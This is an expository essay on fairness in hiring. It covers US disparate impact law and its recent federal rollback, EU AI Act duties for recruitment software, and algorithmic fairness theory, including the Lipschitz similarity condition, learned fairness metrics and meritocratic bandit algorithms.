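In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. A consulting firm had based the exams on interviews with officers and observation of their work. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of black and of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, the pass rates were 58% for white, 32% for black and 20% for Hispanic candidates. Black candidates' pass rates were 59% and 54% of the white rates, well short of four-fifths, and no black candidate scored high enough for the vacant posts. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment.

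The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters in 2009. It held that discarding results because of the race of those who did well is disparate treatment, unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A gap in pass rates can start such a case but does not settle it. The majority thought that New Haven had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative. The dissenters doubted that an exam with a large written component was a good way to choose people to command a crew at a fire.

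The decision left employers free to consider race when designing a test to give everyone a fair opportunity. They can't adjust the marks afterwards, because Congress banned different cut-offs and score adjustments by race or sex in 1991. Michael Briscoe, a black candidate who said that he had the best oral mark among the would-be lieutenants, later sued New Haven because the written part counted for 60% of the total. A different weighting of the same answers would have produced a different "most qualified" candidate. In 2011 an appeals court let his case go ahead.

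### The federal retreat since April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", on 23 April 2025. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on the theory. It also directs the attorney general to repeal or amend the regulations that apply the theory to recipients of federal funds under Title VI, another part of the Civil Rights Act.

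The EEOC soon withdrew from most of this work. Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* describes an internal memorandum under which the agency would close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. The agency was expected to send the people who filed those charges letters allowing them to sue on their own.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It left the disparate impact provisions of Title VII in place but read them much more narrowly. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements would be presumptively job-related. An applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that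 an available alternative would work just as well at no greater cost. On this reading, disparate impact is only a tool for detecting likely intentional discrimination.

Other agencies then changed their rules. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

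The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists this among ten planned actions and gives November 2026 as the projected date. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In June, however, the White House's regulatory office extended approval of record-keeping under the same guidelines until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

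In July the EEOC proposed to end the yearly reports that tens of thousands of private employers file on the demographics of their workforces. According to Seyfarth, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that employers would still need such data for disparate impact analyses and validation studies. Without figures on race and sex, neither an employer nor an applicant can take the first step in the order of proof.

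### What remains in force

None of this has repealed the 1991 provisions, and rejected applicants can still sue under them. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is neither a court ruling nor a statute, and says it binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds every federal agency. Either way, judges can reject it. The Uniform Guidelines never had the force of a statute either. The EEOC (2026) says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. An employer that stops checking its tests because the government has lost interest therefore still runs a risk in court. The opinion also doesn't address the separate law on age discrimination, which is part of the basis for Mobley v. Workday, a case about screening software.

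State law also remains in force, although the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the 2025 order directs the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides it. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. New York City requires annual audits of automated hiring tools, and the audits must report the same kind of ratio that the four-fifths rule uses.

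In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a group of parents' challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The parents say the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American children. A lower court dismissed the case because Asian American children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. Balingit (2026) explains in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that such a policy intentionally discriminates. The case is about intent, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it could also affect disparate impact in employment.

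### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

European Union law calls its version of disparate impact "indirect discrimination". An employer must show that a practice with unequal effects serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone has been rejected. The Act classes software as high-risk if it is used to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

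Makers of such software must manage its risks, document how it works, and build it so that people can oversee it. Their training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and they must examine it for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Employers who use the software must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties concern the quality of the process, so a maker could fulfil them without meeting a standard as specific as the four-fifths rule or proving that each feature is job-related.

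The act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. A separate ban on software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

### Group balancing or irrelevant requirements

The case against disparate impact liability starts with how common unequal effects are. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that it is hard to find a job qualification that doesn't have a disparate impact on some group. If so, nearly every employer could face a claim and would need a defence. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a validation study, depending on its type. Employers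 who can't afford a study can protect themselves more cheaply by selecting people from each group at equal rates, and then someone loses a job because of race. The office cites New Haven as an example of this pressure because the city threw out its exams although it would probably have won in court.

Defenders reply that an employer with a good reason for its requirement can defeat the claim unless someone finds an equally good alternative. Title VII also states expressly that it doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. She considers this test especially useful for AI systems that may reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.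 An employer that has never examined its own requirement may have no discriminatory intent to find.

Both sides worry about a better applicant losing to a worse one. An employer may pass over a stronger candidate because of race, in order to balance groups, or because the candidate lacks a diploma the job doesn't require. Which happens more often is an empirical question, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues mainly from court decisions and legal scholarship, not from data on how employers behave. Its worry about cost is reasonable, especially for small firms, but a simpler way to validate tests would address it without presuming that most tests are relevant.

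That presumption would make a difference in a case like Griggs. The office suggests that Duke Power's conduct was suspicious anyway, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day the law took effect. But suppose another firm, without that history, requires a diploma out of habit, and its employees without diplomas work just as well as the rest. Griggs would require the firm to show that the diploma matters, but under the office's reading the firm could probably keep the requirement by giving a plausible reason, like the one Duke Power's vice-president offered.

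## Similar treatment for similar applicants

An employer that has shown a test to be job-related still has to decide how much each mark should matter. With a pass mark of 65, an applicant who scores 65 gets through and one who scores 64 doesn't, although nobody would expect them to work differently. To limit such jumps, Dwork and colleagues proposed that the more alike two applicants are for the task, the closer their chances of selection must be. A lot of later work on individual fairness builds on this rule.

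### The Lipschitz condition

The rule relies on a task-specific distance, written d(x, y), which gives each pair of applicants a number. A distance of 0 means that two applicants are alike in everything that matters for the job, and a distance near 1 means that they differ greatly. A selection rule M gives each applicant a probability for every possible outcome. For every pair of applicants, it must satisfy

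D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The simplest choice is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two applicants' probabilities for each outcome. If the only outcomes are selection and rejection, this distance is the difference between their chances of selection. Mathematicians call a limit of this kind a Lipschitz condition.

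Suppose a firm measures the distance between two applicants as the difference in their test marks divided by 100. Applicants with 70 and 60 marks are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of selection may differ by at most 0.1. The firm may give them chances of 0.6 and 0.5, but a pass mark of 65 would give them 1 and 0, which breaks the condition. The firm can't use any pass mark, because without an element of chance everyone's probability is either 0 or 1, so any two applicants less than 1 apart must get the same answer. If the applicants' marks cover the whole range, the firm can only take everybody or nobody. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that this holds for yes-or-no rules on any continuous range of applicants. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, mentions a similar objection about the law, that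 such a strict reading of "treat like cases alike" would forbid a minimum driving age.

The firm could allow steeper differences by dividing the marks by 20 instead of 100 and capping the distance at 1. Chances could then rise from 0 to 1 over 20 marks. The condition doesn't determine which scale is right.

When there are many applicants, even a gap of 10 percentage points between two similar applicants' chances can be too large. British graduate roles attract 141 applications each, so the average applicant's chance is about 0.7%. At distance 0.1, an employer could give one applicant a 10% chance, fourteen times the average, and a very similar applicant no chance. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version that limits ratios, in which one applicant's probability of any outcome may be at most e^d times the other's. At distance 0.1 that is a factor of about 1.1, so if one applicant has a 1%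 chance, the other must have at least 0.9%.

Both versions protect only people's chances of being selected. The rule is fair only before the draw, as explained in lecture slides from Duke University. Afterwards, one of two very similar applicants may have the job while the other does not.

### Maximising value under the condition

Many selection rules satisfy the condition for a given distance, so an employer can pick the one that suits it best. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might set the distance, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. The employer would decide only how much each outcome is worth to it. Finding the best rule is then a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

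For example, suppose a firm is deciding which of three applicants to interview. It expects to gain 6 from interviewing X, but to lose 1 from interviewing Y and 3 from interviewing Z. X and Y are 0.1 apart, Y and Z are 0.4 apart, and X and Z are 0.5 apart. The firm chooses probabilities between 0 and 1 that maximise

6p_X − p_Y − 3p_Z

subject to |p_X − p_Y| ≤ 0.1, |p_Y − p_Z| ≤ 0.4 and |p_X − p_Z| ≤ 0.5.

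Without these limits, the firm would interview only X and gain 6. With them, its best rule is to interview X for certain, Y with probability 0.9 and Z with probability 0.5, for an expected gain of 3.6. If the firm had a fixed number of interview slots, it would also require the probabilities to sum to that number.

### When groups have similar selection rates

The condition isn't defined in terms of groups, but it limits how far their selection rates can differ. The limit depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the different kinds of applicant, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where the work of moving part of a pile is the share moved times the distance it travels. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if D is the statistical distance and no two people are more than 1 apart, the Earthmover distance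 equals the largest gap in selection rates that the condition allows.

Suppose half of the men have 80 marks and half have 60, while half of the women have 70 and half have 60. If the distance is again the difference in marks divided by 100, turning the men's distribution into the women's means moving half of it by 0.1. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.05, so the selection rates can differ by at most five percentage points. The condition allows a much larger gap when the groups are further apart. In the earlier loan example, the better loan reached 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. If low and high scorers are 1 apart, 80% of the distribution has to move by 1, so that 80-point gap was the largest the condition allows.

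An institution may want equal selection rates even when the groups are far apart. Dwork and colleagues describe "fair affirmative action" for this case, which keeps the condition within each group but relaxes it between them. A program matches each member of the minority with members of the majority so that the matches cover the majority evenly and the total distance between matched people is as small as possible. Each member of the minority then gets the average of their matches' chances of selection. This makes the selection rates nearly equal, and matching by distance helps prevent the institution from deliberately choosing weak members of the minority. Limits within groups would not be enough on their own because, as Shah (2026) notes in *Elicited Adaptation*, they would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another.

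### Where the distance comes from

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the distance, which has proved difficult. Dwork and colleagues wrote that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework was justifying the assumption that the distance is available. Fifteen years after their first draft, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still describes this as a recurring challenge.

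One source of a similarity measure is expert judgement. Lenders already compare people by credit score, and some colleges compare them by a mix of grades and test marks, so Dwork and colleagues wanted institutions to publish the comparisons they make. Where no such measure exists, a panel of experts could judge every pair of applicants. But 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, and few people are used to giving consistent numerical ratings of how different two applicants are.

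*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) therefore relies mostly on easier questions, such as whether applicant A is more like B or more like C. A human arbiter answers these to sort everyone by similarity to one reference applicant, then gives numerical distances for a few people along the list. If one applicant is 0.5 from the reference and another is 0.3, the two must be at least 0.2 apart, so their chances can safely differ by up to 0.2. They could be as much as 0.8 apart, in which case the rule is stricter than necessary. Adding more reference applicants reduces this problem. Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons for each reference.

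Ilvento assumes an arbiter who is free of explicit bias, knows the job, never changes her mind and never contradicts herself. If there are several arbiters, they must agree on everything. A relaxed version allows small errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes methods that can learn a fairness metric from groups of people that someone has marked as comparable.

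Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask no numerical questions and allow for mistakes. They assume that respondents make random errors, more often when the two distances being compared are nearly equal, and that the true distance is a weighted combination of differences in recorded features. Under these and some technical assumptions, they proved that their estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people grows. They also trained models to be fair by the learned distance, using simulated data and real data on employment, credit card default and diabetes. Measured by the true distance, the models' fairness differed by less than 1%. But a computer supplied all the answers, based on a "true" distance the researchers had generated at random. For 120 simulated people it gave about 840,000 answers,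 far more than a panel of experts could.

The method in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) needs only a limited number of distance judgements, but its guarantee is weaker. It requires that similar sets of people receive similar treatment on average, and it covers only sets listed in advance. If the list includes a comparison between men and women with engineering degrees, a firm can't mark down the women in general. But it can still treat one woman much worse than a man with the same record, as long as the differences average out.

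Researchers have also begun to check distance measures against people's sense of fairness. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers see pairs of defendants who are very similar by a proposed measure but have very different risk scores for reoffending. If the crowdworkers think the difference in scores is fair, the measure has probably left out something they consider relevant. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most existing work improves the distance measure but under-specifies how close two people must be to count as similar.

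Shah calculated how much more a firm may have to change applicants' scores when communities disagree about the standard. Suppose four applicants have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel wants the first two scores to differ by at most 1/6, and the last two as well. Another panel wants the same limit for the middle two. A firm can satisfy either panel without changing any score by more than 1/12. But if it doesn't know which standard will apply and has to satisfy both, it must change some scores by 1/4, three times as much. With n applicants, the largest change can be up to n − 1 times as big. Shah also collected human judgements of similarity, but these were about criminal defendants, so employers can learn little from them about which job applicants are alike.

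### Equally bad treatment

A rule that rejects everyone satisfies the condition under any measure of distance between applicants, because it treats them all the same. Fleisher uses this to argue that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, because if a university turned everybody away, students who could have succeeded there could rightly complain. Fleisher considers the reply that this would be unjust but not unfair, but doubts that injustice and unfairness can be separated in this way, and thinks we would not be tempted to correct a rejected student who called it unfair.

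A more practical reply is that employers want to hire people, so a firm that maximises its own gain won't reject everyone. But the same motive can still harm good applicants. Suppose, in the interview example, that interviewing Z would cost the firm 6 instead of 3. Its best rule would then cut Z's chance from 0.5 to 0, and to stay within the limits it would also cut Y's chance from 0.9 to 0.4 and X's from 1 to 0.5. X's chance halves because Z costs more to interview, even though X is as good as before. Ben-David and colleagues give a starker case, in which a rule accepts one of many similar applicants and rejects the rest. Rejecting her too would make the rule fair by changing only one decision, but nobody would be better off.

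The condition also doesn't distinguish between favouring good applicants and favouring bad ones. If a firm that prefers its best applicants replaces every chance p with 1 − p, all the gaps stay the same, but the firm now prefers its worst applicants. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a useful condition should identify whom a rule has mistreated. The ordering demand does this because it forbids giving a less qualified applicant the higher chance.

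### The moral judgement inside the distance

Measuring similarity requires deciding which differences count. Fleisher compares two universities that both consider race. The first uses a program that learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. It predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each can satisfy the condition by using a measure of distance between applicants that reflects its own use of race. The condition therefore does not distinguish between them, although most people would judge the two universities very differently.

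According to the Duke University slides, any selection rule is fair under some distance. An employer only has to define the distance between two applicants as the difference in their chances of selection under its rule. Ben-David and colleagues say that the condition "outsources" the question of fairness to whoever chooses the distance.

The reply is that a distance can still usefully record moral judgements that people have already made. Fleisher finds this promising and gives an example. Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a wealthier family. If wealth shouldn't count, the distance between them might be 0.01. A program trained on past admissions gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7. That gap of 0.2 is much larger than the distance, which exposes a preference the college had not meant to have. However, this check can restrain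 an employer only if somebody else controls the distance, as Dwork and colleagues envisaged.

The people who supply the distance may also have unnoticed biases. Random mistakes cancel out over many answers, but shared biases don't. If most arbiters see a woman's degree as slightly different from a man's identical degree, asking more arbiters will only measure that bias more precisely. Ilvento excludes only explicit bias, and the method of Olson and colleagues would build a shared bias into the distance. Fleisher recommends also checking the results with group fairness measures, which can reveal biases that appear only across many decisions.

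### Qualifications on different scales

Fleisher's last objection is that some qualifications can't be put on one scale. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable. But if the two had been equally qualified before, the extra 20 points should have decided it in Claire's favor.

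This is a problem for a numerical distance. Alice is an imaginary ideal applicant. Fleisher reasons that since the committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire, they must be equally far from Alice, both before and after the retake. But the better score also brings Claire closer to Alice, so her distance would have to shrink and stay the same, which is impossible.

The committee could avoid the contradiction by denying that indecision means equal distance from the ideal. It could say that Bridget is 0.05 from Claire both before and after the retake, and that the retake moved Claire by only 0.01. These numbers are consistent and don't imply that either applicant is better. But the committee would struggle to explain why it chose 0.05 and not 0.2, even though the choice determines how much the two women's chances may differ. Fleisher suggests that a partial ranking by similarity might replace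 the numbers. Bridget and both versions of Claire would have to be tied in that ranking, however, and it couldn't set a limit on the gap in chances.

### Individual and group fairness

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) disputes many researchers' view that the two kinds of fairness conflict. Binns describes an employer whose program favours men. After the employer adjusts it, a man who loses his interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that the man and the employer make different assumptions about whether the recorded qualifications show how similar people are, and that their dispute is not a clash between two principles.

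Suppose a college believes that applicants from group A face obstacles that lower their SAT scores by 100 points on average. It could set its distance so that an applicant from A with 1500 counts as similar to one from B with 1600, as Dwork and colleagues had already suggested, or it could require equal selection rates for the two groups. Both policies follow from the same belief. If the obstacles account for the whole difference between the groups, the adjusted scores have the same distribution in both, so the Earthmover distance is zero and the Lipschitz condition guarantees equal selection rates. A college that attributes the difference to personal choices could compare raw scores instead. The corresponding group measure would be calibration, which requires that applicants with the same prediction have the same chance of success in either group.

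Binns shows that people can accept both kinds of fairness without contradicting themselves. But the college still has to agree on the 100 points, and an adjustment based on a group average doesn't fit every applicant. An applicant from A whose parents paid for a tutor gets the adjustment, while an applicant from B who worked nights doesn't. The second applicant could accept that A is worse off on average and still feel unfairly treated. A more detailed distance could help, for instance by giving more credit to someone who took an exam in a second language, as Binns suggests.

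The usual definition of similarity makes such adjustments harder. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it by non-sensitive features, which leaves out race and sex. Leaving them out can also mislead an employer that cares only about talent. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering, while the most talented in the majority go into finance. An employer that looks for finance degrees and ignores group membership would overlook the most talented members of the minority.

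Binns argues that individual fairness relies on generalisations, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same prediction, based on how similar people did in the past. Two applicants with identical CVs would have identical chances, even if a conversation would show that only one of them understands the job. Binns is replying to people who favour individual fairness because they object to judging anyone by generalisations.

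## Never favouring a less qualified applicant

The similarity condition lets an employer give its worst applicants the best chances, as long as chances change gradually from one applicant to the next. Joseph and colleagues rule this out by applying the ordering demand to employers who don't know anyone's merit at first and learn about it by hiring.

### The order condition

Computer scientists call this kind of learning a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, a learner chooses one of k options and sees only that option's reward, just as a firm sees the work of only the person it hires. Each round stands for a vacancy and each option for an applicant. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the new employee does, and an applicant's merit is the expected reward from hiring them.

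As before, pᵢ is applicant i's chance of selection, now in a given round, and mᵢ is the applicant's merit. A learner is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of applicants,

pᵢ > pⱼ only if mᵢ > mⱼ.

The employer sets δ, the maximum chance that the learner breaks the rule even once. With δ = 0.05, that chance is at most 5%. If δ were zero, the learner could never prefer one applicant to another, because a run of luck can make a weak applicant look strong.

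The condition assumes that rewards are accurate. If managers mark down one group's work, the condition protects the applicants the managers like. In some fields, people don't agree on what the reward is. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* gives the examples of science funding and college admissions, which have no agreed ground truth for the quality of a selection.

A firm that hires its ten best applicants satisfies the order condition, but it breaks the similarity condition if the tenth and eleventh are nearly equal, because it hires one and rejects the other. A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance satisfies both conditions but ignores merit. According to *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020), meritocratic fairness assumes that people have intrinsic merit, while scores based on a measure of similarity may or may not reflect merit.

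*Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) uses "meritocratic fairness" for a different rule, under which chances within a group are proportional to merit. If the four applicants with merit 90, 85, 85 and 70 competed for one post, their chances would be about 27%, 26%, 26% and 21%. The order condition allows those chances but doesn't require them.

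### Chained intervals

An employer who knows everyone's merit can follow the order condition and still get the highest expected reward, by hiring the best applicant and drawing lots if several tie for first place. But the usual methods for learning who is best involve favouring some applicants before there is enough evidence that they are better.

One standard method is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). For each option, it keeps an interval that very probably contains the option's true merit, and it picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. That end may be high because the option has done well, or because the employer has little experience of it and the interval is still wide. UCB therefore tries unfamiliar options, but it sometimes chooses a worse applicant with a wide interval over a better one with a narrow interval.

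Suppose a firm hires one trainee a month, and each month one graduate from each of four colleges applies. The firm can't tell graduates of the same college apart, so each applicant's merit is their college's success rate. After some years, the firm has the following intervals for these rates.

| Applicant's college | Interval for the success rate | Chance under UCB | Chance under the order condition |
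|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.60–0.80 | 1 | ⅓ |
| East | 0.55–0.70 | 0 | ⅓ |
| South | 0.40–0.58 | 0 | ⅓ |
| West | 0.20–0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The intervals for North and East overlap, so the East applicant may be as good as the North applicant, and the firm must not give North the higher chance. East and South also overlap, between 0.55 and 0.58, so they must have equal chances too. All three therefore have the same chance, even though the intervals for North and South don't overlap and the firm is already confident that North is better than South. Joseph and colleagues call such intervals chained. West's interval lies below the whole chain, so the firm can drop West permanently.

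In their algorithm, the firm finds the interval with the highest upper end, picks an applicant at random from everyone chained to it, and updates the interval for that applicant's college. As evidence accumulates, the intervals shrink and the chain breaks up. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true success rates. In that case, everyone outside the chain is less qualified than everyone in it, and everyone in it has the same chance of being picked, so the firm never favours a less qualified applicant.

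This caution lowers the expected success rate. If the true success rates are at the midpoints of the intervals, UCB's choice succeeds 70% of the time, while a random pick from the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. A fifth college with an interval of 0.30–0.42 would link South to West, so each of the five applicants would have a one-in-five chance of selection, and the expected success rate would fall to 49%. The intervals also shrink slowly. With δ = 0.05, the firm would need to hire roughly 1,000 graduates of North to get an interval as narrow as 0.60–0.80.

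### How much longer learning takes

Regret adds up what the learner loses, compared with an employer who always picks the best applicant. Over T rounds, the regret of the chained-interval algorithm is at most on the order of

√(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)).

The average loss per round becomes small only when T is much larger than k³. Without the order condition, algorithms such as UCB need only about k rounds.

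The cube comes from two effects. While the firm picks at random among k colleges, it hires from each about t/k times in t rounds, so each interval is about √(k/t) wide, ignoring constants and logarithms. A chain of k intervals can be k times as long, or √(k³/t), and the firm may be hiring from the bottom of it. With ten colleges, this length is 1 after 1,000 rounds, which is the entire scale, and 0.1 after 100,000. A firm that hires one trainee a month would take 83 years to get through the first 1,000 rounds, though a large lender makes decisions much faster.

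Joseph and colleagues proved that no algorithm that obeys the rule can do much better than this cautious one in the worst case. Their proof uses colleges whose success rates rise in small steps from about one third to two thirds. Each college is equally likely to have either of two neighbouring rates, so any two neighbouring colleges have the same rate a quarter of the time. The firm must give neighbours equal chances until it is nearly sure that they differ. Since the steps are 1/(3k) wide, this takes about k² observations of a college, and a firm choosing at random sees each college on average once every k rounds. The firm therefore has to choose at random for about k³ rounds. During those rounds it succeeds about half the time, while the best college's graduates succeed at least two thirds of the time.

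The firm would still face this loss if it dropped the ordering requirement and promised only equal chances for people of equal merit, because the proof relies on neighbours who may be exactly equal.

### Learners that must admit ignorance

Real applicants have more features than the name of a college. If a firm can learn how features relate to merit, it can judge people it has never seen. Joseph and colleagues show that how fast a firm can learn this under the order condition depends on an older problem, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner receives cases one at a time. For each, it must either make a prediction very close to the truth or output "I don't know" and then receive the result. A good KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

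An employer can turn a KWIK learner into a fair selection rule. If the learner outputs "I don't know" for any applicant, the employer picks at random from all applicants. Otherwise, the employer puts a narrow interval around each prediction and uses chains as before. The employer loses most in the random rounds, so a learner that rarely outputs "I don't know" gives a selection rule with low regret.

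The conversion also works in the other direction. One can estimate an applicant's merit with a fair selection rule by pairing the applicant with imaginary rivals of merit 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the rule favours the applicant over a rival at 0.6 but favours a rival at 0.7 over the applicant, the applicant's merit is very probably between the two, because a fair rule only favours better applicants. If the rule gives the applicant and the rival equal chances at several values, the right answer is "I don't know". So a fair selection rule can learn quickly only if the matching KWIK problem is manageable.

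How quickly fair learning can work depends on how merit is related to the features. If merit is a weighted sum of d features, a KWIK learner needs to output "I don't know" a number of times that grows roughly with d³, and fair learning is feasible. Fair learning becomes very slow if merit is a conjunction, meaning that an applicant succeeds only with every feature on an unknown list. For example, a borrower might repay only with a college degree, a clean driving history and no previous default.

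Without the order condition, conjunctions are easy to learn. The lender starts by assuming that every feature is necessary. When no applicant has all of them, it picks someone at random, and if that person repays, it crosses off every feature the person lacked. Its regret grows only with k²d. But while it is learning, it prefers applicants it knows to be good over equally good ones it can't yet recognise. With the condition, regret can be on the order of 2^d. For k = 4 applicants and d = 20 features, k²d is 320 and 2^d is about a million.

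Learning takes exponentially long because the lender learns so little from each failure. Suppose all 20 features are necessary, and applicants arrive in order from those with the fewest features to those with the most. From each failure, the lender learns only that the applicant lacked a required feature. The next applicant has a new combination of features, and those could be exactly the ones required. The lender therefore can't be sure about anyone until it has seen nearly every combination.

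### One formula for all applicants

The 2016 model assumes that one applicant from each of k groups arrives in every round, that each group has its own formula for merit, and that the employer hires exactly one person. Separate formulas can make sense if, for example, SAT scores mean different things in different groups, but most employers don't receive one applicant per group. A second paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), drops these assumptions. It measures everybody's merit with the same weighted sum, needs no information about groups, and allows several posts.

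The employer fills the posts chain by chain, starting from the top, and draws lots only in the chain where the posts run out. With two traineeships, the graduates from North, East and South would each have a two-in-three chance of getting one. With three, all three would be hired. West's graduate would be hired only if there were a fourth traineeship.

The average loss per round also falls sooner. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier guarantee for weighted sums becomes useful only after d³k⁶ rounds, and the new one after d²k⁴ in the same setting. For ten groups and five features, that is 125 million rounds against 250,000. If one formula fits everybody and the employer fills one post at a time, the figure is d²k², or 2,500 rounds for ten applicants. With 141 applicants, the average for a British graduate role, it rises to about 500,000. These guarantees cover the worst case, so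 an employer may learn faster in practice.

Learning can also become impossible. Suppose the available options form a complete circle, so that every option has others extremely close to it in merit. However much data the learner collects, there are neighbours it can't tell apart, and they link all the options in a chain around the circle, so a fair learner has to keep choosing at random forever. If there is a clear gap between the best option and the next serious candidate, the learner can eventually settle on the best one, and a wider gap lets it do so sooner.

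### What the condition protects

Regret alone is a poor guide to whether applicants are treated fairly. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026), which still uses the order condition, argues that a learner can have low total regret while repeatedly disadvantaging the same participants. Suppose North and East are equally good, but the first trainee from East happened to fail. A careless firm might then hire only from North. It would incur no further regret, because North's graduates are as good as East's, but no East graduate would get a job there.

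The guarantee is still modest. Joseph and colleagues call their version "weakly meritocratic" because it would allow a lottery. They also decline to allow a small share of unfair rounds, even though doing so would make learning easier, because all of those rounds could fall on one small group.

They also simulated how many people an ordinary learning algorithm treats unfairly. In each of 10,000 rounds, ten people applied, and the employer could hire as many as it liked. Over all the rounds, a version of UCB rejected nearly 400 people while hiring someone less qualified in the same round. In another simulation, with a majority and a minority group, members of the majority were more likely to be rejected in this way. UCB scores applicants by the highest plausible estimate of their quality, which favours those whose estimates are more uncertain, and the estimates for the minority were more uncertain.

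Four hundred out of 100,000 applicants is a small number, and the employer in this simulation could avoid wronging them by hiring everyone in the chain. An employer with a fixed number of posts has to draw lots instead, and then better applicants often lose to worse ones. In the trainee example, North's graduate is very probably better than South's, but each has the same chance of getting the job. The order condition ensures only that North's graduate never has the lower chance. Someone who cares mainly about how often the best applicant gets the job would prefer UCB. The case for the order condition is stronger for someone who thinks an employer owes each applicant a justification at the time of the decision, since "we were still learning" is a weak reason to prefer a worse candidate.

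### Applicants with incomparable scores

So far, a reward of 0.7 has meant the same thing for every applicant, but sometimes no common scale exists. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017) gives the example of a department that can fill three posts in any subfield. Citation counts, publication standards and even the style of recommendation letters differ between subfields, so the department can't tell from the raw numbers whether an economic historian is better than a game theorist.

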